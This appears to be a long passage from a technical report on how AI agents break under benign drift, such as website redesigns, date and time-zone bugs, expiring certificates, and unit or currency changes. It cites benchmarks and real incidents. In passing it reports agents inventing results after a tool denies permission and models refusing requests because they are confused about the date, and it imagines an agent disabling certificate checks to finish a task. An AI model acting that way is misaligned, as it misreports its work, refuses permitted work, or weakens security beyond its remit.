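The agents in these experiments looked at the page before each action, which takes a model call per step. To save time and money, some developers instead record how to reach each control and replay the record. The record may be a selector (a short address for an element in the page's code) or a click position in pixels.

Stored steps fail under changes that a fresh reading would barely register. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, lists several harmless variations that can break brittle selectors, including A/B tests (in which a site shows different designs to different visitors), translated versions, and layouts that adjust to the size of the window. The way they fail depends on the kind of record:

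- A selector that names an identifier, such as `#pay-button`, fails loudly if the identifier changes.
- A selector that counts, such as "the second button in the third row", may match a different button after a redesign and raise no error.
- A click position nearly always hits something. If a new banner pushes the page down by the height of one row, the click lands on the row above the intended one.

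Reading the page afresh does not help an agent if its harness then uses an old selector to click. In one of the tests by Ge and colleagues, on an imitation of TikTok, the search button was visible, but the clicks failed repeatedly because the fallback selectors did not match the new page's code.

### The same tasks on six versions of a site

In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) isolated the effect of a redesign by changing each website's design while keeping the goals and underlying data the same. They built three websites: an encyclopedia filled with articles from Simple English Wikipedia, a news site, and a shop with about 1.18 million products. Each site has six versions. The first five imitate designs from about 2000 to the mid-2020s, and the sixth is a plain modern layout for the encyclopedia and news site and an older research design for the shop. They wrote 231 goals, such as finding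 a fact or ordering a product, and posed each one on all six versions, which makes 1,386 tasks.

The versions differ in how they work as well as how they look. The oldest encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page, accepts only exact titles and has no tables of contents for long articles. The 2024 news site hides its search box until the visitor clicks an icon. The three oldest shops put product details on separate pages, while the next two put them in tabs. The average number of elements an agent can use on a shop page ranges from 4 to 35, depending on the version.

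The table shows the percentage of tasks that three untrained models completed, from their worst version to their best.

| Model | HTML | Accessibility tree | Marked screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | 20.4–27.8 | 19.4–27.5 | 2.6–21.4 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B Thinking | 10.4–15.2 | 9.4–16.5 | 1.3–12.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 12.6–19.7 | 15.2–21.7 | 7.4–14.8 |

For the first Qwen model, the gap between the best and worst version was 7.4 points with HTML and 8.1 with the accessibility tree, but 18.8 with marked screenshots. The model was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the type of input. Gemma's gap was about 7 points with each type of input, although with marked screenshots its best score was double its worst.

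Some gap would appear by chance even if the versions were equally hard. With 103 goals, each attempted three times per version, random variation could separate the best of an agent's six scores from the worst by up to about 6 points on average. The text gaps are only slightly larger than this, while Qwen's gap of 18.8 points is far larger.

The advantage of text also comes mostly from the oldest designs. With marked screenshots, Qwen-3 VL 8B scored 2.6%, 4.5% and 7.8% on the first three versions, then 21.4% on the fourth. The change from the fourth version to the fifth is closer to a redesign that an agent might meet today, since websites do not normally return to designs from 2001. In that change, the model lost 7.2 points with marked screenshots, 4.2 with HTML and 8.1 with the accessibility tree. On this evidence, text input protects an agent against unfamiliar-looking pages but not reliably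 against the latest redesign.

Agents given plain screenshots scored too low to compare, with Qwen-3 VL 8B completing only 0.6% of tasks. Much of this is probably because the benchmark's click and typing commands refer to elements by numbers that plain screenshots don't show. The result is therefore little evidence about agents that click by coordinates.

People first tried each task on one randomly chosen version, then repeated the ones they had failed and the harder ones on all six. They completed 97.1% of the tasks on every version, so those tasks were achievable in every design, though some designs may have been harder to use than others.

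### Training on one design and on several

Training made the dependence on a particular design much stronger. Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B, a small text model, on successful runs from different versions and tested it with the accessibility tree. The table gives the percentage of tasks it completed.

| Training data | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
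| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on version 1 raised the model's score by one point on that version but lowered it by nine on version 5. A developer who tested only on version 1 would have seen the small gain but missed the loss. The model's score fell steadily as the designs moved further from the one it was trained on. The Llama model that Chen, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on an original API had the same weakness when the API changed.

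Training on several versions is the obvious remedy, but recording examples by hand for each version is slow. The researchers' method, TimeTraj, relies on the fact that a plan such as "search for the product, open its page, check the price" survives a redesign better than a list of clicks. It has four steps:

1. Language models draft a plan for each training goal.
2. A person tries the goal on one version and adds checkpoints to the plan.
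3. GPT-5 follows the plan on all six versions while the software records its actions, reasoning, plans and notes.
4. A checker discards the failed runs, and the small model learns to imitate the rest.

In a trial with 20 goals, the human work took 27 seconds per goal, while ordinary recording took 1 minute 57 seconds. GPT-5 succeeded in 757 of 768 training tasks with human-corrected plans, but in 60–70% of a smaller sample without the corrections.

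After training on all six versions, Qwen-3 4B's overall success rate rose from 20.4% to 37.7%, and Llama-3.1 8B's rose from 0.7% to 27.0%. These tests used new goals, but the models had seen the designs in training. The last row of the table above is a better guide to a future redesign, because that model was not trained on version 6. The score in that row rose from 23.0% to 29.7%, compared with 38.5% when the training included version 6.

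Training on varied designs was not enough by itself. Qwen-3 4B scored only 18.5%, below its untrained score, after training on all six versions with the recorded actions alone. The gains came when it also learned to reproduce GPT-5's reasoning, plans and notes. The table also doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, since five versions supplied about five times as many examples as one.

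Ishmam and Marino give a mathematical reason to expect that variety matters. Let k be the number of versions in the training data and M the number of examples from each. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L_new ≤ L_train + c/√(kM) + c/√k, where c = B√(log(4|Θ|/δ)/2).

Here L_train is the model's average error in imitating the training examples, L_new is its expected error on a new version, B is the largest possible error and |Θ| is the number of different models that training could produce. More examples from the same version shrink only the middle term, and only more versions shrink the last term. The result assumes that each version is drawn independently from some fixed range of designs, whereas a real redesign usually builds on the previous one. For a real model, c is so large that the formula can show which way the error would change but can't give a usable estimate of its size.

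The remedy also has limits in practice. The score of Qwen-3 4B Thinking, a variant that reasons at length before acting, fell from 29.5% to 27.9% on the unseen version after training on the other five. For the ordinary Qwen-3 4B, training on all versions raised every score but left a gap of 5.8 points between the best and worst, about the same as before. Training first on version 6 and then on version 1 made models worse on version 6, so retraining an agent on each new design may make it worse on old ones, which matters during an A/B test, when both old and new designs are in use.

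The experiment used only open models with at most 12 billion parameters, because training requires access to a model's weights. The designs are reconstructions from archived pages, and the first five span about two decades, whereas a real redesign moves from one version to the next. In the table, the move from version 1 to version 2 lowered the score of the model trained on version 1 by about four points, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

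### Stronger models and real releases

Layout changes also lowered the scores of the larger models in *StressWeb*, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. When elements changed size, angle and position, Claude Opus 4.5 went from passing 55.0% of checkpoints to 41.6%, and GPT-5.2 from 55.5% to 49.1%. With the unexplained double click, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 28.9% and GPT-5.2 passed 23.4%. GPT-5.2 used an average of 96 of its 100 permitted steps in that test, compared with 66 on the original sites, which suggests that it often repeated actions that no longer worked.

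*OpenApps* (2025) ran more than 10,000 tests with seven agents, including ones based on Claude and OpenAI models, on many versions of the same apps. Success rates differed considerably between versions. The paper argues that repeated tests on a single version measure only part of an agent's unreliability, because a deployed agent will meet many versions. But these versions are alternative designs and settings, not a record of changes any company made.

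Successive releases of real software are closer to benign drift than artificial changes are. Ge and colleagues ran their small model on four releases of Linkding, a bookmark manager, with 22 tasks on each. It completed 18 tasks on the oldest release and 19 on each later one. A difference of one task in 22 is no evidence of an effect, in contrast to the large drops on artificial changes.

*A Decade in a Day* (2026) applies the same idea to desktop programs. It uses the same tasks on four releases of each program, with one fixed harness and a checker for the finished file, so only the release differs. It counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which reduces random variation but hides lost reliability. If an agent's chance of success per attempt fell from 90% to 50% after an update, its score under this rule would fall only from 99.9% to 87.5%. A company that runs its agent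 once a month gets one attempt each time, so it would see the drop from 90% to 50%.

### How quickly websites change

These experiments don't measure how often redesigns happen, but benchmarks that use live websites offer indirect evidence because their tasks expire. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 randomly chosen tasks from Mind2Web, a collection published in 2023 with a recorded path for each task, and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated path. Nobody could complete the invalid tasks any longer, for instance because the site had changed its structure or removed a feature. If the tasks expired at a steady rate over roughly two years, about 27% of the remaining ones expired each year.

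The 47% figure is most relevant to agents that replay stored steps. It overstates the risk for agents that read the current page, because they may complete a task even if its recorded path no longer exists. The figure also includes tasks that expired for reasons other than a redesign.

Counts of tasks broken by website changes are uncertain, as WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 popular websites, shows. For *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), two people inspected every task. More than 75 contained fixed dates, and many of these tasks had expired because the dates had passed, not because the websites had changed. Developers who tested their agents on WebVoyager had disagreed about which other tasks were impossible. Browser Use removed 55 tasks, Skyvern eight and Convergence three. According to the audit, many of the 55 were difficult but possible. Skyvern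 also made some tasks easier, for example by accepting a cookie recipe with 4.5 stars where the original required five.

One study may reuse another's list of excluded tasks. *RMSWeb* (2026) excludes 55 WebVoyager tasks as outdated and not fixable by updating their dates, but it bases its selection on Browser Use's, so its count is not an independent measurement.

The audit's best-known result is weak evidence of drift. Akkil and colleagues tested OpenAI's Operator agent on a revised set of 535 tasks and measured a 68.6% success rate, while OpenAI had reported 87% on WebVoyager. But Akkil and colleagues had replaced easy tasks with harder ones and required the agent to use the named website, and OpenAI had left out an unknown number of tasks. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

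A more recent check, *WebFovea* (2026), suggests that updated content or unreachable sites often make tasks unusable. It reviewed 100 tasks on live sites. In 13, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition, and 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network.

Benchmark maintainers try to remove the effects of these changes. Xue and colleagues promise to replace expired tasks in their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with new ones of similar difficulty, and *RMSWeb* tests all its models within the same period so that they face the same websites. Both practices make comparisons between models fairer, but they also remove the cases that would show whether an agent that worked before a redesign still works after it.

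## Dates, clocks and calendar rollovers

A date can break an agent even if nobody changes anything around it, because the clock eventually reaches a value that some software handles wrongly. Such dates are much easier to predict than other kinds of drift. Suppliers seldom announce a new menu, but anyone can look up the next 29 February, and a security certificate contains its own expiry date. However, an agent's developers rarely know which dates matter to the software it depends on.

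### A date code that outgrew its integer

Exchange is a Microsoft mail server that many companies run on their own machines. Its scanning engine checks messages for malware and downloads frequent updates. In January 2022 each update had a ten-digit version number, with two digits each for the year, month and day, followed by a four-digit sequence number. So the first update of 1 January 2022 was 2201010001.

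The software tried to store this number as a signed 32-bit integer. One of the 32 bits records the sign, which leaves 31 for the size, so the largest number that fits is

2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647.

| Date of update | Version number | Distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2021 | 2112310001 | 35,173,646 below |
| 1 January 2022 | 2201010001 | 53,526,354 above |

The dates give numbers that stay below the limit throughout 2021 and exceed it from the first day of 2022, so the format was certain from the outset to fail at that new year.

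According to Microsoft's *Email Stuck in Exchange On-premises Transport Queues* (2022), the server logged the error `Can't convert "2201010001" to long`, the scanning engine crashed, and messages piled up in the queues. Exchange 2013 servers could receive the same update without their queues crashing. Microsoft published a fix the same day, but administrators had to apply it on each affected server. The fix installed an update numbered 2112330001, which reads as 33 December 2021. This number still fits in 32 bits, and the software treats it as newer because it is higher than any number from the real December.

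The failure was obvious in the server's log but easy to miss elsewhere. One administrator commented under Microsoft's post that staff had come back from vacation to find no email since 1 January. An agent collecting invoices from one of those mailboxes would have found no new messages, which is a valid result, and might have reported that nothing was due.

Other counters return to zero instead of causing an error. GPS satellites, for example, have traditionally broadcast the week number in 10 bits, which can count only 1,024 weeks. The count restarted in April 2019. A receiver that doesn't correct for this reports a date almost 20 years too early. The date is in the right format, and an agent that reads it gets no error message.

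### Leap days and year boundaries

The simplest way to find the date one year from today is to add one to the year. This works on every day except 29 February. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* describes how that shortcut disrupted its cloud computing service:

1. When a new virtual machine started, a program inside it created a security certificate valid for one year. On 29 February 2012 it set the end date to 29 February 2013, which does not exist, so it failed to create the certificate and shut down.
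2. The physical server waited 25 minutes for a signal from the program, then restarted the virtual machine. After three failures, it reported its own hardware as faulty.
3. The control software moved the server's virtual machines to other servers, where the same bug stopped them again.
4. After 75 minutes, the number of supposedly faulty servers in some clusters reached a safety limit, which halted automatic recovery there and alerted staff.

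When a program sent no error message, the recovery software treated the machine as broken. Moving the program to another machine fixes a hardware fault but not a date bug, which is present wherever the same code runs. It is a similar mistake for an agent's harness to respond to drift by retrying.

The repair then caused a second outage. Engineers tested a corrected package on one server without checking its network connection, then sent it to seven clusters at once. An incompatible networking component in the package disconnected every virtual machine in those clusters, including healthy ones. Microsoft reported all services healthy about 34 hours after the bug first appeared.

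A system that has handled past leap days correctly can still fail on the next one. On 29 February 2024, self-service fuel pumps stopped working across New Zealand. Reuters' *'Leap year glitch' shuts some New Zealand fuel pumps* (2024) reported that four fuel companies confirmed failures and that Invenco, which supplied the payment software, blamed a "leap year glitch". Invenco's head of product told the public broadcaster RNZ that the system was down for about 14 hours (*Finding issue behind petrol station leap day glitch took some 'head scratching'*, 2024). The system had run for 15 years without trouble on a leap day, but a recent upgrade had introduced the bug.

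Most agents in use today entered service after 29 February 2024, so their first leap day will be 29 February 2028. Developers who anticipate the problem can test for it by setting a test system's clock to that date. In *NZ Leap Day Self Pay Petrol Pump Failures* (2024), a discussion on a mailing list for time-zone specialists, Doug Ewell remarked that the failures undercut the common complaint that leap seconds cause trouble because nobody can predict them.

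Year boundaries cause a similar problem every January. If a script finds the previous month by subtracting one from the current month, January gives month 0, which usually causes an error. If the script changes the month to December but not the year, the invoice agent requests invoices for the coming December. The supplier's website returns an empty list, and the agent reports that there is nothing to pay. Weeks can also cross the year boundary, so under the international standard, 1 January 2021 belongs to week 53 of 2020.

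### Daylight saving and time zones

Clock changes skip an hour of local time in spring and repeat one in autumn. In Ireland, 1:30 a.m. does not occur on the last Sunday in March and occurs twice on the last Sunday in October. Depending on the scheduler, an agent that makes payments at that time could skip a run or pay twice.

The invoice agent could also fail when it runs outside those hours. Suppose its scheduler starts it at 12:30 a.m. Irish time on the first working day of the month, but its script finds the previous month using UTC, the world's reference time. When the developers test the agent in early March, Irish time and UTC are the same, so the agent works. By 1 April, Irish clocks are an hour ahead. If that is a working day, it is still 11:30 p.m. on 31 March in UTC when the agent starts, and the script returns February. The agent has already paid February's invoices, so it finds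 nothing to pay. In November the clocks match again and the fault disappears, which would make it hard to trace.

*It's About Time* (Tiwari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 151 date and time bugs and their fixes in open-source Python projects. Time-zone mistakes were the largest contributing factor in this ordinary software too. Most of the bugs involved constructing a date or time value incorrectly, and often part of the cause was that a programmer misunderstood how a library behaves, such as which time zone it assumes by default. Most bugs were within a single function and took only a few changed lines to fix. The sample includes only bugs that somebody found and fixed, so it probably underrepresents silent ones.

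Bovenberg's *Python datetime pitfalls* reports that Python's standard library accepts 2:30 a.m. on 26 March 2023 in Paris without a warning, although the clocks skipped that time. If a program converts the value to a timestamp (a count of seconds from a fixed starting point) and back, the result differs from the original.

Governments can also change local time rules, which is the main exception to the predictability of dates. Most computers get these rules from the time zone database, a public record that volunteers maintain. Mani, Barford and colleagues (2019), in *What time is it?*, analyzed 240 releases of the database over 26 years and found 2,283 updates, about 76% of which changed daylight-saving rules. About 20% of the updates that affected future times came out 15 days or less before they took effect.

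Even when the time zone database is updated quickly, the change has to pass through the makers of operating systems and programming libraries before it reaches a device. In 2015, Turkey decided to postpone a clock change because of an election, and made the decision official only about three weeks in advance. The database was updated soon afterwards, but Apple's update for iPhones arrived just three days before the election, and Mani and colleagues describe mass confusion about the time. An agent can have the same problem in a less obvious form if its calendar tool uses the new rules and its scheduler uses the old ones. Their times then differ by an hour, and neither tool reports an error.

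### Expiring certificates, keys and licences

A security certificate lets a program verify that it has reached the right server. It has a start date and an end date, and programs that check it won't connect outside those dates. API keys, which identify a customer to a service, and software licences can also expire. If a developer tests the invoice agent with a 90-day key in March and leaves the key in place, the agent will fail in June when the key expires.

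These failures usually produce an error, but the error may not identify the cause. A service might return the same "permission denied" message for an expired key as for a customer who never had access. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents sometimes invent a result when a tool denies permission. An agent that can edit its own scripts might also respond to an expired certificate by turning off the certificate check, which would complete the task but weaken security.

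Backup systems may not help, because if an administrator installs certificates with the same period of validity on two servers on the same day, both certificates expire together. The remedy is to keep a list of expiry dates, including those for services that only the agent uses, with a person responsible for each.

### How a model learns what day it is

Unlike an ordinary program, which reads the date from the computer's clock, a language model gets the date only from text in its prompt or from a tool. Without either, any date it produces is based on its training data, which ends months or years before the agent runs. That gap widens for as long as the same model stays in service.

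*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses two tasks to test how deeply a model absorbs a date from its prompt. The first asks directly for the current year. The second gives the model an unfinished sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and records the probability of each possible next verb. If "was" is more likely, the model is treating the year as past. The model's implied current year is the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" becomes more likely than a past tense.

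In 13 models without instruction training, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. After instruction training, the stated and implied years were both within a year of that training's own data cutoff. The researchers then tried to move the models to a different year:

- **A year in the prompt** changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases, across 351 target years, but changed the implied year in only 1.7%.
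- **Further training on text with shifted dates** brought the implied year to the target in one of eight models.
- **Direct edits to the model's weights** could shift either year, but an edit that shifted one did not carry over to the other.

A model can therefore give the right date when asked and still choose its words as if the date were earlier. It is less clear whether this affects an agent's actions, because the experiments tested verbs in short sentences rather than tool calls, and the models identified in them are small, open and now old. A correct answer to "what year is it?" does not prove that an agent will, for instance, search for this year's tax rates.

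A model that is mistaken about the date will sometimes refuse to help. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite 2025 accounts by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the programmer Simon Willison as examples of models refusing requests because of confusion over their data cutoff. These are individual accounts, so they do not measure how often this happens.

A date in the prompt can also become outdated during a task. Suppose the invoice agent fetches an exchange rate on Friday afternoon and waits until Monday for someone to approve the payments. In the model's prompt, the approval comes directly after the rate, and unless the harness adds timestamps, nothing shows that three days have passed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that in conversations during which time passes, agents' decisions about when to call a tool were significantly misaligned with people's sense of time.

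### Working out "next Friday" and "last quarter"

An agent that knows today's date still has to interpret expressions that depend on it. A common method is to put the date in the prompt and have the model interpret them. *Indaleko* (2026), a system for searching personal files, gives the model the current timestamp so that it can convert "last Tuesday" into a time range.

Instructions for converting relative dates into ranges are easy to get wrong. *QueryGraph* (2026), a system that plans queries across several tools, includes a prompt with worked examples for 15 February 2026. It converts "last month" to the range from January 2026 to February 2026, and "past 3 months" to the range from December 2025 to February 2026. These examples conflict, because "last month" covers two months if the range includes its final month, and "past 3 months" covers only two if it doesn't. A model that follows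 both examples could fetch the wrong invoices for one of these requests.

Some date expressions have no single correct meaning. On a Wednesday, "next Friday" may mean the Friday two days away or the one after it, and "last quarter" depends on when a company's financial year begins. *Toward Open Earth Science as Fast and Accessible as Natural Language* (2025) tested how Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, interpreted dates in requests for scientific data. It counted the same season a year earlier as a misreading of "last season", but acknowledged that "this spring" could start on either 1 March or the equinox. The model failed most often because it didn't follow instructions, which affected 17% of answers. For example, it listed every day in a range instead of the first and last dates, which can break the program that reads the answer even if the dates are right.

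Exact calculations with clocks and calendars are also hard for small models. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven models on problems such as time-zone conversions, skipped and repeated hours, working days and relative dates. Its most realistic part has 500 questions about situations such as scheduling and billing deadlines, which GPT-5 Pro wrote and three people checked. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly after its format was standardized. The table shows the percentage of these questions answered correctly with a minimal prompt, with an added explanation of the rules and answer format, and with worked examples added as well. It leaves out Llama 3.1 8B, which repeated the minimal prompt instead of answering it.

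| Model | Minimal prompt | Rules explained | With 2 examples | With 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2 | 73.0 | 76.6 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8 | 63.0 | 71.2 | 63.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 28.0 | 45.0 | 42.2 | 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.0 | 20.8 | 33.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0 | 30.2 | 36.8 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.2 | 13.2 | 41.0 | 51.8 |

The drop for GPT-5-nano in the last column is misleading. With eight examples, 88 of its 500 answers were missing, and the scoring counted them as wrong. Its accuracy on the answers it did return rose from 80% with two examples to 82% with eight.

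Better formatting did not reliably make answers more accurate. On a larger set of computer-generated questions, explaining the rules raised the share of Phi-4's answers in a valid format from 74.6% to 97.8%, but its accuracy fell from 40.8% to 35.8%. A harness that checks only the date format would have accepted most of the wrong answers.

Training on generated questions mainly improved accuracy on questions of the same kind. After training on about 60,000 of them, Mistral 7B answered 81.4% of new generated questions correctly but only 45.2% of the realistic ones. Models trained on one version of an API or website similarly depended on that version.

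These scores are a poor guide to the strongest current agents. All seven models are small or low-cost, the prompting tests limited each answer to 128 tokens, and agents can often use a tool for the calculation. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) provides three such tools, which add days to a date, count the days between two dates and find the day of the week. The paper's stated reason is that leap years and month boundaries make unaided calculation unreliable.

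A date tool removes arithmetic errors but cannot determine which period the user meant. The harness can require the agent to give exact dates in its report, so that people can check how it interpreted the request. A finance team can notice a wrong month more easily if the report reads "Paid all invoices dated 1 to 31 March" than if it reads "Paid last month's invoices".

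## Changes of unit, currency, language and number format

The date 03/04/2026 means 3 April in Ireland and 4 March in the United States, so an agent can misread it even if it has today's date. If the supplier's website switches from one order to the other, the page still shows a valid date, but the invoice agent may pay a month early or late. Changes of unit, currency, number format and text encoding also raise no error, because the new value has the right type and passes validation but means something else.

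Many interfaces send only part of a quantity. A quantity q is a number n times a unit u. If an API sends n alone, the agent has to get u from the documentation, a saved procedure or a guess. Suppose the provider switches to a new unit u′. The same quantity now arrives as n′ = q/u′, but the agent still multiplies by u and gets

n′u = q × (u/u′).

The result is wrong by a constant factor, the ratio of the old unit to the new one. A schema that requires a positive number accepts both n and n′, so the meaning changes under an unchanged schema.

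| What changes | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A supplier sells cable by the meter instead of the foot | An order for "300" brings more than three times as much cable |
| Currency | An `amount` field switches from dollars to euros | The agent converts an amount that is already in euros |
| Decimal mark | "1.250" is 1,250 in Germany but 1.25 in Ireland | The agent pays a thousandth of the bill |
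| Date order | "03/04/2026" switches from day first to month first | The agent gets the due date wrong by a month |
| Text encoding (the rule that turns stored bytes into characters) | "Müller" arrives as "MÃ¼ller" | The agent finds no such supplier and creates a second record |
| Interface language | The agent moves to a server in Germany, and a website responds in German | The agent can read the menu but misreads the numbers |

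Some of these changes cause errors for some values but not others. If a program reads the day as the month, the 221 dates in a non-leap year whose day is above 12 become invalid and cause an error. Another 12 dates, such as 5 May, are the same in both orders. The remaining 132 become different valid dates, so whether a test reveals the problem depends on the dates it uses.

### Bulgaria's change to the euro

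Bulgaria adopted the euro on 1 January 2026 at a fixed rate of 1.95583 lev per euro, according to the ECB's *Bulgaria joins the euro* (2026), a press release from the European Central Bank. Suppose the invoice agent also pays a Bulgarian supplier, whose API returns amounts without a currency. One invoice is for 10,000 lev, which is €5,112.92. The agent can get it wrong in two ways:

| Situation | API returns | What the procedure does | Payment |
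|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier switches to euros but the procedure does not | 5112.92 | Divides by 1.95583 | €2,614.19 |
| The procedure switches to euros but the invoice is still in lev | 10000 | Pays the number as it stands | €10,000.00 |

The first payment is 49% too low and the second is 96% too high. The second error could happen even if the developers updated the procedure on the right day, because in January the agent pays December's invoices, which the supplier issued in lev. The two currencies also circulated together for a month, according to the announcement *Bulgaria joins euro area from 1 January*. No single switching date is therefore safe, and the agent needs to know the currency of each invoice.

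The ECB writes the conversion rate as 1.95583, but the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives it as 1,95583. A program that removes commas as thousands separators would read the rate as 195,583.

### Two unit errors in aviation and spaceflight

On 23 July 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel and glided to a former air force base at Gimli, Manitoba. Everyone on board survived. Canada was moving to metric units, and the 767 was the airline's first aircraft type to measure fuel in kilograms instead of pounds. Its fuel gauges were not working, so the crew measured the fuel in liters and calculated the weight. They multiplied by 1.77, the weight of a liter of fuel in pounds, instead of about 0.8, its weight in kilograms.

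The flight needed 22,300 kg of fuel. The tanks held 7,682 liters, which the crew multiplied by 1.77 and took to be 13,597 kg, so they added 4,917 liters when they needed about 20,000. The factor of 1.77 converts liters to pounds, which was correct for the airline's older planes but wrong after the change to kilograms. The plane left with about 22,300 pounds of fuel, less than half the required weight.

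NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 to a unit mismatch that had existed from the start, so the error was not drift. A contractor's software reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, while NASA's navigation software treated the figures as newton-seconds, a unit smaller by a factor of 4.45. Testing the two programs together could have revealed the mismatch before launch, whereas a test of the invoice agent in 2025 would have found nothing wrong with its treatment of lev.

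Language models also make unit errors when no unit has changed. *Enhancing Reasoning to Adapt Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Applications* (2025) tested models on drawing shapes in millimeters with a software library that uses micrometers by default. Some ignored the requested unit, and others wrongly treated the default as millimeters, nanometers or meters. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), unit and coordinate mix-ups were the most serious source of error when agents planned spacecraft routes. Evaluators could mistake such an error for drift if they had not tested the agent before a unit change.

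### How often agents notice a wrong value

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found that agents notice error messages far more often than plausible wrong values. It tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems, such as travel booking and share trading. The models were a reasoning model and an ordinary one from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each faulty trial had one timeout, missing tool, renamed parameter or corrupted value. Corruption changed a number by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field, and later calls worked normally. A language model that wasn't told whether there was a fault then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a person's in 85.9% of the cases both coded.

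| Tool result | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 306 | 26.8% |
| Wrong value in the right format | 374 | 58.8% |
| Timeout error | 379 | 91.6% |
| Missing-tool error | 273 | 91.2% |
| Renamed-parameter error | 284 | 91.2% |

The three errors require different responses, but agents noticed them at almost the same rate, which suggests that the error message was what alerted them. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. They were more likely to change their next action but recovered no more often.

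Corrupted values rarely changed the final state of the simulated system. After corruption, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as a normal run, while two normal runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. But this measure does not count wrong figures in the agent's report, and the result is less reassuring for an agent that uses the value to make a payment.

Detection was lower in *RITE*, which used 167 cases from nine e-commerce workflows. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, noticed between 21% and 34% of the wrong values. The rates are lower partly because *RITE* counted an error as noticed only if the agent also tried to address it. The models completed 72–83% of tasks with correct values but only 28–40% with wrong ones. They noticed wrong numbers more often than any other type of error, but their success rate on those cases was still only about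 30% of normal.

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* gives a more favorable result. It changed one important tool result in each of 3,175 question-answering runs, and agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs it judged. But every later tool call returned unaltered results, which gave the agents a chance to correct themselves. A supplier that has switched to euros returns amounts in euros on every call, so later calls to that supplier would not offer the same chance.

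These experiments injected faults into test systems, so they do not show how often deployed agents fail after a real change of unit or currency.

### Tests of units, numbers and dates

A model can miscalculate even when the units are clearly labelled. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave five open-weight systems the same word problems with the quantities in different units, such as 200 cm instead of 2 m. Four systems lost less than three percentage points of accuracy, but Mistral Small 4 fell from 98.0% to 69.9%. In 265 cases its answer was wrong by an exact power of ten. Atta-Duncan also found that the study's checking program rejected many correct answers because they were in a form such as 8.23 × 10³. A new number format can therefore break the software around a model even when the model handles the format correctly.

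*1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt et al., 2026) tested models on 336 sums in six number formats. Most large models handled unfamiliar formats fairly well when they could answer in any format, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly. When the answer had to keep the original format, accuracy was lowest for numbers such as 922.436,38, which use a decimal comma and points between groups of digits. Including two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 20–60%, but describing the format barely helped. The researchers removed 55 sums whose numbers did not clearly fit the six formats, so the results give little guidance on how models read "1.250" on its own, which could mean 1,250 or 1.25.

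Tests of dates also tend to avoid ambiguity. *PRIMETIME* (2025) deliberately leaves out dates such as 03/04/2024. *Date Fragments* (2025) includes both day-first and month-first formats, but the scoring instructions given for its benchmark in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) accept any valid reading of an ambiguous date. An agent could therefore get full marks for a reading that would lead it to make a payment on the wrong day.

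If a label is missing, a model may default to a familiar unit. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) asked models for financial facts without specifying a currency, and on average they answered in US dollars 80% of the time. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) found that models could often infer a user's country from one or two clues but still answer in the wrong units. Telling the models to identify the country first greatly reduced the problem. Both studies tested what models write for users, so they are only indirect evidence of how an agent reads an unlabeled amount from a tool.

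### Agents on localized websites

Monjur, Nisar and colleagues built six websites for *LoWAgent* (2026), including a shop, a railway ticket office and a government portal, each in five languages. The code and the 450 text-based tasks are the same in every language. For five of the eight models, the table shows the percentage of tasks completed in English and the change in percentage points for each of the other languages.

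| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4 | −3.7 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3 | −7.3 | −6.6 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6 | −11.2 | −8.9 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2 | −14.4 | −10.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | −16.0 | −11.6 | −12.7 | −34.5 |

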